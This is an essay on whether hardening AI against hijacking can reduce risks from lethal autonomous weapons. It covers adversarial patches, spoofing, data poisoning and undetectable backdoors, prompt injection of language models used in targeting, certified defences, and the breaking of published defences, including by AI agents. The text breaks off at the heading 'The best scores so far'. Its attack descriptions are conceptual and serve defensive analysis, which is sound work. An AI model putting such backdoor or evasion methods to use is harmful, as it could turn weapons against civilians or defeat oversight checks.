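# Hardening AI against hijacking, and whether it can reduce the risks of lethal autonomous weapons

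## What hijacking an autonomous weapon means

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones have existed for decades. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find enemy radar transmitters and dive onto them on its own. Many newer designs rely on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from large numbers of examples. Such software can pick out a tank in a camera image, which the Harpy could not. But an enemy can study how the software fails and cause those failures on purpose.

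Hijacking a system means making it serve an attacker's purpose instead of its operator's, by taking control of it or deceiving it. Hardening means changing the system, its training or its surroundings to make hijacking harder. Both matter more as armies buy more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic systems across the American forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Diplomats have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Because they were still arguing over texts in Geneva in 2026, there is interest in what engineers could do in the meantime.

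### Which weapons count

Governments have no shared definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The usual starting point is the Pentagon's revised directive, which describes a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can strike without prior approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this has little effect because the directive defines an operator as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition.

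The definition therefore depends on the human's role. A remotely piloted drone falls outside it, because a person watches the video and chooses the target. So does a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what an operator has selected, even if it flies the final stretch on its own. The same machine can fall inside or outside the definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operators reportedly still make the final decision on every strike. That restraint comes from design choices and operating procedure, either of which can change.

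Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. If a person really decides whether to act on the recommendation, the software is not an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition should still extend beyond the drone to any software that can select and engage targets without a human operator, because such software will increasingly make the lethal decision.

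It is unclear how many fully autonomous weapons are in use. Just Security reports that Russia's V2U drone can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

### One drone, from sensor to radio link

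Imagine a small winged drone with a warhead. A crew launches it toward a patch of countryside ten kilometres across, with orders to find and destroy armoured vehicles.

The drone carries a daylight camera, a heat camera and a receiver for satellite navigation. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Jamming leaves the drone without a satellite position. Spoofing can give it a wrong one, and the navigation software may then compute a point inside the permitted area while the drone circles over a town outside it. An attacker can also alter the scene in front of the camera. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the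 light falling on a stop sign. An AI system classified the sign as a 30-mph speed limit, although people would hardly have noticed the change.

The detector is a neural network that takes each camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.93". An attacker can fool it with an adversarial input, which is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong output. Mathematically, the attacker usually starts with an image *x* that the model *f* labels correctly and looks for a change δ, no bigger than some small limit ε, that makes *f*(*x* + δ) a different label. Amoroso and colleagues recall experiments of this sort in which neural networks mistook slightly altered pictures of school buses for ostriches and of turtles for rifles. An enemy on the ground cannot normally edit the drone's pixels, so the change has to be made physically, for example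 with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that must keep working as the height, angle and light change. Such a patch can waste the drone by hiding a tank, or get passengers killed by making the detector label their bus a tank.

The enemy may also have poisoned the detector months before launch, by corrupting the data or the process from which it learned. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A poisoned detector might pass every test its buyers set and still ignore any vehicle with a certain symbol on its roof. Vignard (2017), in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces much of this danger to the supply chain. Militaries adopt commercial parts and add security afterwards, and any of those parts may contain a deliberate backdoor or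 an accidental flaw.

Next, the tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a path, so that the drone follows one vehicle instead of reacting to each frame separately. This filters out momentary errors, so a patch that works in one frame out of fifty will probably achieve nothing. But the tracker also extrapolates, so if a pattern nudges the box in the same direction over several frames, the track can slide off the tank and settle on the car beside it.

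The weapon then applies a decision rule. In our example, it might attack if the label is on the target list, the score is above 0.9, the position is inside the permitted area and the track has held for two seconds. Somebody who knows the rule can exploit it without malware. Paul Scharre, an American analyst whom Vignard quotes, calls this "behavioral hacking", the use of a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. An enemy could, for instance, tow a wrecked tank into the yard of a clinic to draw an attack there.

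In some newer systems, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, helps turn reports into tasks for drones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists one example, Scale AI's Defense Llama, as demonstrated for command and targeting. A language model receives its orders and its information through the same channel, with no firm barrier between them. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the information, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions could be in a radio message that is sure to be intercepted, or in words on a rooftop that a camera will pick up.

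Flight control turns the chosen target into motor speeds and rudder angles. The computer it runs on has bugs, like any other. An attacker may be able to use a flaw unknown to the maker, called a zero-day, to install code that overrides every earlier stage, however good the detector is.

Last, the radio link carries video back to the crew and orders out to the drone, including the order to abort. An enemy can jam it or, with the right codes or a flaw in the protocol, send commands over it. The link is the main weakness of today's remotely piloted drones. CSIS writes that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when it is cut, which is partly why armies want autonomy. But a drone that no longer needs the link depends even more on its detector and its decision rule. The crew also can no longer monitor it, and Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was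 still working correctly, and how they would repair or recall it if they learned of a flaw.

Returning the decision to a person helps, provided that the person has sound information. Amoroso and colleagues describe an attack on the explanations that some AI systems attach to their outputs. Researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The system still labelled it a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who relied on manipulated explanations to catch mistakes would be worse off than one who had no explanations.

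Hijacking a fleet of drones may take an enemy less effort per drone than shooting them down, because drones of the same type run the same software. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Eckersley (2018) warns that whoever can seize one drone may be able to seize all of them. Mixing several kinds of software in a fleet would limit the damage, but Vignard observes that it would also make the systems harder to test and to run together.

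### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its numerical weights. Training a network involves computing how the error changes when each weight changes. The attacker does the same calculation for the pixels of an image, makes the small change that would raise the error fastest, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. One method is to feed the model many inputs and observe the outputs. Another is to train a substitute on similar data, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and then try the altered images on the real model, where they may also work. Eckersley judged white-box attacks "very easy" and black-box attacks still fairly efficient, and described model stealing, in which an attacker uses repeated queries to learn a system's internal structure.

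A soldier under a hostile drone cannot show it ten thousand test images to find one that fools it, but armies do recover and study crashed enemy drones, including any model on board. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, so an attacker may start with a good substitute for the drone's model. It is therefore prudent to assume an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat.

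### Robustness, reliability and security

Engineers usually measure a detector by how often it is right on a large set of ordinary images. That is reliability. Robustness is how well the system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or when an attacker has chosen them. For small changes to an image the difference fits on two lines, where *y* is the correct label:

Reliability: the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*

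Robustness: the probability that *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ no bigger than ε

The second number can never exceed the first, since "no change at all" is one of the permitted changes, but it can be far lower. Reliability is an average over the inputs the model happens to encounter, while robustness depends on the worst change the attacker can make. A model can do very well on average and fail almost everywhere in the worst case. The formula covers only small changes. A snowstorm, a new paint scheme or a tarpaulin over a tank is not a small δ, and a detector may withstand small changes but not large ones like these, or the reverse.

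Computer security is a separate problem. A typical software bug makes a program do something the programmer didn't intend, and a patch corrects it. An adversarial input can produce the wrong output even when the code has no bugs. But making a detector robust to such inputs doesn't help if an intruder can replace the file that contains it. Eckersley expects attacks that combine code with deception of the neural network, so defenders have to understand both.

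The Pentagon has gradually written both into its rules. Its 2012 directive listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain as causes of failure alongside human error, malfunctions and coding errors, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires protection against tampering and orders the armed services to design AI that is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the 2023 document gives little guidance on what this means in practice. For example, it does not specify how large an update to a model has to be before the weapon needs a new review.

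### Six risks

Hijacking is only part of what worries people about autonomous weapons. Six risks are worth keeping apart, because hardening bears on them very differently.

1. Takeover by an enemy. Someone gains control of a drone, or of a fleet, and turns it on its owner or on civilians. Vignard mentions a further cost: the army might have to ground every weapon of that type while it worked out whether the cause was malfunction, human error or attack.

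2. Deception into hitting the wrong target. The owner keeps control throughout, and the weapon strikes the bus.

3. Error with no attacker present. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Eckersley's point is that these models typically cannot tell when they are looking at something strange, so they give no warning.

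4. Unwanted escalation. Automated forces on two sides could react to each other faster than anyone can step in. Vignard compares this with two booksellers' pricing programs that drove a textbook worth less than $40 to more than $23 million before somebody noticed. Neither program had malfunctioned. A military version, a "flash conflict", might start by accident, or a third party might set it off.

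5. Deliberate unlawful use by the owner. A government orders its drones to fire on a crowd, and they do. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders.

6. Spread to new users. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and cheap autonomous weapons could reach militias, criminals and governments that could never have built them.

Takeover and deception require interference by an enemy, and escalation may involve it. When the owner uses the weapon unlawfully, there is no such interference, so nobody has hijacked it. A well-hardened drone carries out the unlawful order more reliably than a poorly hardened one.

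### The proposal

The idea at issue is that technical work on hardening could reduce some of these risks without waiting for a treaty.

No army wants a weapon that the enemy can steer, so on takeover and deception the interests of armies and bystanders largely coincide, which is not true of most restraints on weapons. A state can harden its own drones alone, this year, without trusting its rivals or admitting their inspectors. Inspection is an obstacle to a treaty because, as Vignard notes, it is difficult to imagine states opening their code to outsiders. Partial progress also helps, since a drone that is twice as hard to fool is worth having even if someone can still fool it. Hardening would remain useful under a treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons, because those weapons would still need protection. The proposal is to reduce some of the risks, which hardening could do even if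 it didn't limit the spread of these weapons or restrain a government that means to do wrong.

It depends on several things. The defences have to hold against an enemy who has studied them. Defences against an attacker's patch would ideally also help with the desert and the snowstorm, because otherwise the third risk is unchanged. Commanders must not cancel out the gains by trusting the hardened weapon with more dangerous jobs. Armies also have to do the work, which even a strong interest does not guarantee. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of ten officials each building a military AI system. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor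 the system continuously in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

Bogosian is among those who favour the technical route. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian's forum post from the time of a 2017 open letter against autonomous weapons, argues that military equipment is generally well hardened already and that weapons are a good place to test AI safety because the demands there are the strictest. The claim about existing equipment looks too confident. Vignard cites the Pentagon's director of testing, who concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the weapon systems tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a more careful case. They want governments to agree on testing standards through a standing forum that can revise them, rather than a fixed treaty, and argue that each state could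 run the tests itself without revealing secrets. They also want outright bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that command soldiers.

Most of the critics object to relying on hardening, not to hardening itself. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty and does not regard national policy as a substitute. Vignard expects stronger defences to prompt stronger attacks. Eckersley wants armies to fund robustness research, pursue international agreements and, for now, keep machine learning out of target selection. Amoroso and colleagues make the strongest technical objection, arguing that adversarial inputs and poisoning exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning that cannot be patched. They consider a human the dependable safeguard, because a person would never make an error such as mistaking a bus for an ostrich.

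## What can be proved about hardened models

A neural network labels an image by running the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

A toy network with a single layer shows why a tiny change to an image can change the label the network chooses. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common size in research, consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of those numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each number up or down by 0.01, the score shifts by only about 0.04, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can move each number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the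 score, so nothing cancels and the score drops by about 15. Both altered images would look the same as the original to a person.

Deeper networks can make this worse, since a change that grows in one layer may grow again in the next. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which a change to the input can grow on its way to the output. If ten layers can each double a change, the whole network may multiply it by as much as 1,024. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, plot the scores of an ordinary network around one small photograph. The correct label leads by 10.2 points, yet a change of size 0.07 is enough to wipe out the lead. (Size here means straight-line distance: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the root.)

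### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is for an image x whose correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

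S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that move no pixel value by more than 0.03, and E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the permitted change that does the most harm to each image. The outer part looks for the weights that keep this harm as small as possible. Adversarial training does both in turn:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random starting point within S.
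2. Take one step of a white-box attack, moving every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the image has left S, bring it back to the nearest permitted point. In symbols, x becomes Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the move back into S.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

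Training with ten attack steps per image takes roughly eleven times as much computation as training without them. Using fewer steps is risky because, according to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), networks trained against a one-step attack were inadequate against an attack with repeated steps.

If step 3 always found the worst permitted change, a small enough loss on an image would prove that no attack within S could fool the network on that image. But the search finds a bad change, which may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around sample images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do significantly better. This is decent evidence but not a proof, and Brau and colleagues point out that the method minimises a lower bound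 on the worst-case loss. So researchers need to measure how well such networks resist attack, as they do in the benchmark experiments.

Checking every possible change exactly is impractical for large networks. For a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Researchers who want guarantees mostly use methods that sometimes fail to certify a safe answer.

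### A guarantee from noise

Randomized smoothing is the best known of these methods. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. Given an image, g makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each pixel value in each copy, runs f on them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

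Suppose that f gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so for p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

The proof is based on the worst f consistent with p, which is a classifier that divides the space of images in two with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that f, a change of size d lowers the top label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other f with the same p does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change, some f with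 the same p would fail.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, moves each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a normal picture file. Suppose the enemy paints a square on a tank. If the square fills 50 by 50 pixels of the image and changes each of the three colour values in those pixels by 0.5, it alters 7,500 values. The size of the change is √7,500 × 0.5, or about 43.3, which is 37 times the largest change the guarantee covers.

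Adding more noise doesn't help. Even if f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the method can certify a radius of only about 4σ with 99.9% confidence. Reaching 43.3 would require a σ of nearly 11. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the image unrecognisable.

Smaller amounts of noise also reduce accuracy considerably. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted the images that g both labelled correctly and certified out to a given radius. With σ = 0.25, g labelled 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified 12% at radius 3, but its accuracy fell to 44%.

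Certification is also slow. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover three kilometres. Getting an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. When the vote is close, g abstains, and an attacker can cause this with changes slightly smaller than R. If a weapon holds fire when g abstains, this protects the people on the bus, but it also lets the enemy stop the weapon from firing.

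### The best certificates so far

Since 2019 much of the improvement has come from using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists results on ImageNet. The highest are from DensePure, a 2022 diffusion method that certified 67.0% of images at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2, but took 36 minutes per image. The paper's own method certified 45.7% at radius 1 in under three minutes. Its guarantee is weaker because it relies on an estimate of the network's local Lipschitz constant, and if that estimate is too low, the certified radius will be too large.

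*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) picks the noise level separately for each image. On ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy was 74.0%, and it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. An existing classifier with the noise level σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images at radius 1 (52.4%) but could certify none at radius 2. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% ordinary accuracy and 32.7% certified at radius 1.5. DensePure certified a higher percentage at the larger radius of 2, so newer results are not always better, although differences in test images and set-up make close comparisons unreliable.

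The other main approach designs the network to have a limited Lipschitz constant, which is the most it can magnify a change in its input. The gap between the network's top two scores then gives a safe radius without sampling noisy copies, so an unlucky sample can't produce a false certificate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks up to two billion weights and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, against 14.2% for an earlier model of this kind. They consider smoothing unsuitable where security is critical because even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high. At thirty frames a second, that rate would produce nearly two false certificates a minute. Their own networks avoid this problem, but they label only 41.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

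Certificates can also mislead. A classifier that labelled every picture "tank" would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. The certifying program may also have flaws, because the theorems concern exact numbers and computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited such flaws in a published certifier, getting it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which there were many adversarial inputs.

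### Certificates for patches

A painted patch changes few pixels but can change them completely, so defending against it requires a different kind of guarantee. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced one that works with any image classifier. The defence blanks out parts of the image with square masks, chosen so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is.

A patch 32 pixels wide takes up 2% of a 224-pixel image. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. With six positions across and six down, 33 pixels apart, the masks must be 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks then hides about 8% of the image.

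The defence first classifies the image under each of 36 masks in turn. If all the answers agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and classifies the image again with every other mask added, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same under all of these second masks, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a test image, engineers check that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, no patch of that size can beat the defence, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows about the defence. This is because some mask will cover any patch the attacker adds. Under that mask, the picture is identical to the clean one with the same mask, so the classifier answers correctly, and it still does whichever second mask the defence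 adds. A wrong answer can only come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. When the defence then adds the mask that covers the patch, the answer becomes correct, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the defence kept 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. DensePure certified slightly more, 67.0% at radius 1, but against faint changes to every pixel, which are a less realistic attack than a patch. Masking works only if the classifier is good at recognising partly hidden objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original defence certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the masks confused the networks.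 Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

Certifying an image in that experiment took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs. Nine masks would need only 45 runs, but each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18% of the picture. *CertMask* (2025) offers a scheme whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, and tests it on patches of up to 3% of the image. Whoever sets up PatchCleanser's masks must also decide in advance how large a patch to expect, because the width of the masks depends on it.

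A weaker guarantee is that the system will detect an attack, even if it cannot recover the right label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove that their method detects every harmful patched version of the images it certifies. Detection may be enough for a weapon, which can then hold fire.

All of these methods put one label on a whole picture, whereas the drone's detector has to find several objects and draw boxes around them. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to detectors. It divides the image along a series of vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one side at a time, runs an ordinary detector on what remains and merges the resulting boxes. Some of the masks remove the whole patch, and the detector can then find the object in the part still visible. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size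 in advance, and the method lowers performance on images without a patch by about 1%.

The guarantee covers only patches that hide an object. It would help an army whose enemy is trying to conceal a tank, but it would not protect civilians on a bus from being killed because a patch made the system identify the bus as a tank.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that in one simple setting a classifier must give up some accuracy on ordinary examples to be robust to attack. Each example has one strong clue to its label, which is right, say, 90% of the time, and the attacker cannot alter it. It also has many weak clues, which together identify the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can shift them slightly. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time, even under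 attack. To do better on ordinary examples, a classifier must side with the weak clues when they contradict the strong one. The attacker can then fool it by shifting the weak clues to create that contradiction. With these numbers, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be right at most 9% of the time under attack.

The result assumes that the attacker can make the weak clues look as they would for the other label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such examples are not properly adversarial, since under a stricter definition the attacker must leave the true label unchanged. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that in standard image collections, pictures from different classes lie further apart than the changes attackers usually make, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and the trade-off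 is not intrinsic.

The second reply seems right about those collections, but it shows only that a good classifier exists, and nobody has yet trained one. All the certified models described above give up accuracy for robustness. Military targets are also probably not as well separated as benchmark photographs. Armies disguise tanks as trucks and build decoys that look like tanks, and the better the disguises and decoys are, the closer the problem comes to the setting in which the trade-off is unavoidable.

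### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The guarantees described so far concern attacks on a finished model, but a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor earlier. The main theorem on this threat comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected.

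The first construction uses digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check who sent a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model. If certain details of the input form a valid signature, the model returns whatever label the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Testers without the key could try inputs for centuries without finding one that triggers the backdoor. This holds for any model, but only against black-box testing, because someone who could read the model might spot the check.

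Even a complete inspection of the weights and training data does not reveal the second construction. The supplier uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proof covers a kind of learning that builds on randomly chosen features, not modern networks in general.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this second construction, from 2022, was so weak that an attacker without the key could produce better adversarial inputs by ordinary means. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider class of networks, but only where honest suppliers also deliver models containing deliberately scrambled code, which an army could refuse to buy. The 2026 paper constructs provably far stronger backdoors for deep networks.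 They are statistically undetectable, which means that an inspector could not reliably find them even with unlimited computing power.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the training process must learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't show how to get them. It also doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, or suppliers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

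It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a known pattern. For example, if the correct answer h(x) is a simple linear function, then h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r) for any r. Instead of asking the suspect model about x, the user picks r at random, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random, so it almost never contains the trigger, and repeating the process with new values of r and taking the most common result corrects the occasional wrong answer. The method relies on a pattern in the correct answers, which the supplier cannot tamper with, but it is hard to see what the equivalent pattern would be for photographs of tanks.

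Smoothing gives some protection as well. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier f, including one with a backdoor, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change a certified answer. A symbol painted on a roof would be far larger than that radius. An army could probably protect itself more dependably by training its own models and generating its own random numbers, because the 2022 theorem concerns a dishonest trainer, though the army would still have to trust its own staff.

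### From the model to the weapon

Every certificate rests on an assumption about what the attacker can do, which an enemy may violate. Suppose a cloth two metres square lies on a vehicle's roof, and the drone's camera sees an area of ground 20 metres across. The cloth fills 1% of the picture, within a guarantee for patches of up to 2%. As the drone dives and the view narrows to 10 metres, the cloth fills 4%, so the guarantee no longer applies in the last moments before impact. The enemy could also lay out two cloths or use smoke. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that what users expect from the word "guaranteed" can create security risks. A commander who hears that a detector is certified might reasonably assume that the guarantee covers such cases.

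The guarantees also stop at the model's output, so they do nothing against spoofing or an intruder in the flight computer.

Even within the assumed limits, a certificate proves only that a model's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all similar images. A detector trained on forest scenes may mistake a desert lorry for a tank and still have a strong certificate for that answer. To certify that the answer is right, the system would need access to the correct label while running, and no current method comes close to providing that.

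Even a correct label would not settle whether a weapon should attack. A programmer can specify exactly what a flight controller must do and then prove that the code does it, but nobody has specified, in terms of pixels, what makes something the right target. Under the laws of war, an object's status depends on how the enemy is using it and what destroying it would achieve at that moment, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target. If an enemy towed a wrecked tank into the yard of a clinic, a perfectly robust detector would correctly recognise it as a tank from every angle, and the drone would attack.

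## What benchmark experiments show about defences

Most defences for neural networks come without a mathematical proof of robustness, so their designers test them by attacking the defended model and counting how often it still gives the right answer.

### How researchers score a defence

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include ships, trucks and horses. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has searched for the most harmful change to each image within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit is usually 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

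A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. If an attack causes errors on 300 of 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy is at most 70%. It could be 20% if a better attack would cause errors on another 500. A weak attack therefore produces a misleadingly high score, and the designers of a defence often choose the attack used to test it.

Some defences block an attack without making the model any safer. White-box attacks use the model's gradient to search for changes to an image that will fool it. If a defence adds random noise, or puts the image through a step that flattens the gradient, the search stalls, but the changes that would fool the model still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An adaptive attacker can search on a copy of the model without the flattening step, average over many runs to cancel the noise, and then try the resulting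 image on the real model. A test that omits adaptive attacks measures only how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

To make scores comparable, a public leaderboard called RobustBench runs the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, on every model it lists.

### How attackers broke published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Their designers had claimed that all nine were secure against white-box attack, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper presented ways to get round each type of masking.

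Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but seldom thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

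A 2024 case shows what the tuning involves. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" feeds the network each image at several resolutions, adds random noise and combines the outputs of several layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it on CIFAR-10 with the designers' own code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8%, close to the best models of the time. A plain gradient attack with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%. Attacking a copy that simply averaged the layers' outputs, then transferring the resulting images to the real model, lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and longer searches with a different measure of error lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues remark that, apart from adversarial training, all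 defences without a proof have eventually been broken.

Breaking a defence this way takes skilled labour, which AI is beginning to supply. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an AI agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had discovered attack algorithms that outperformed every one of more than 30 existing methods. Those algorithms work on language models, not image detectors, and need access to the weights. Even so, the 2020 conclusion about automation now looks less secure, and an army should expect attacks to become easier to adapt.

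### The best scores so far

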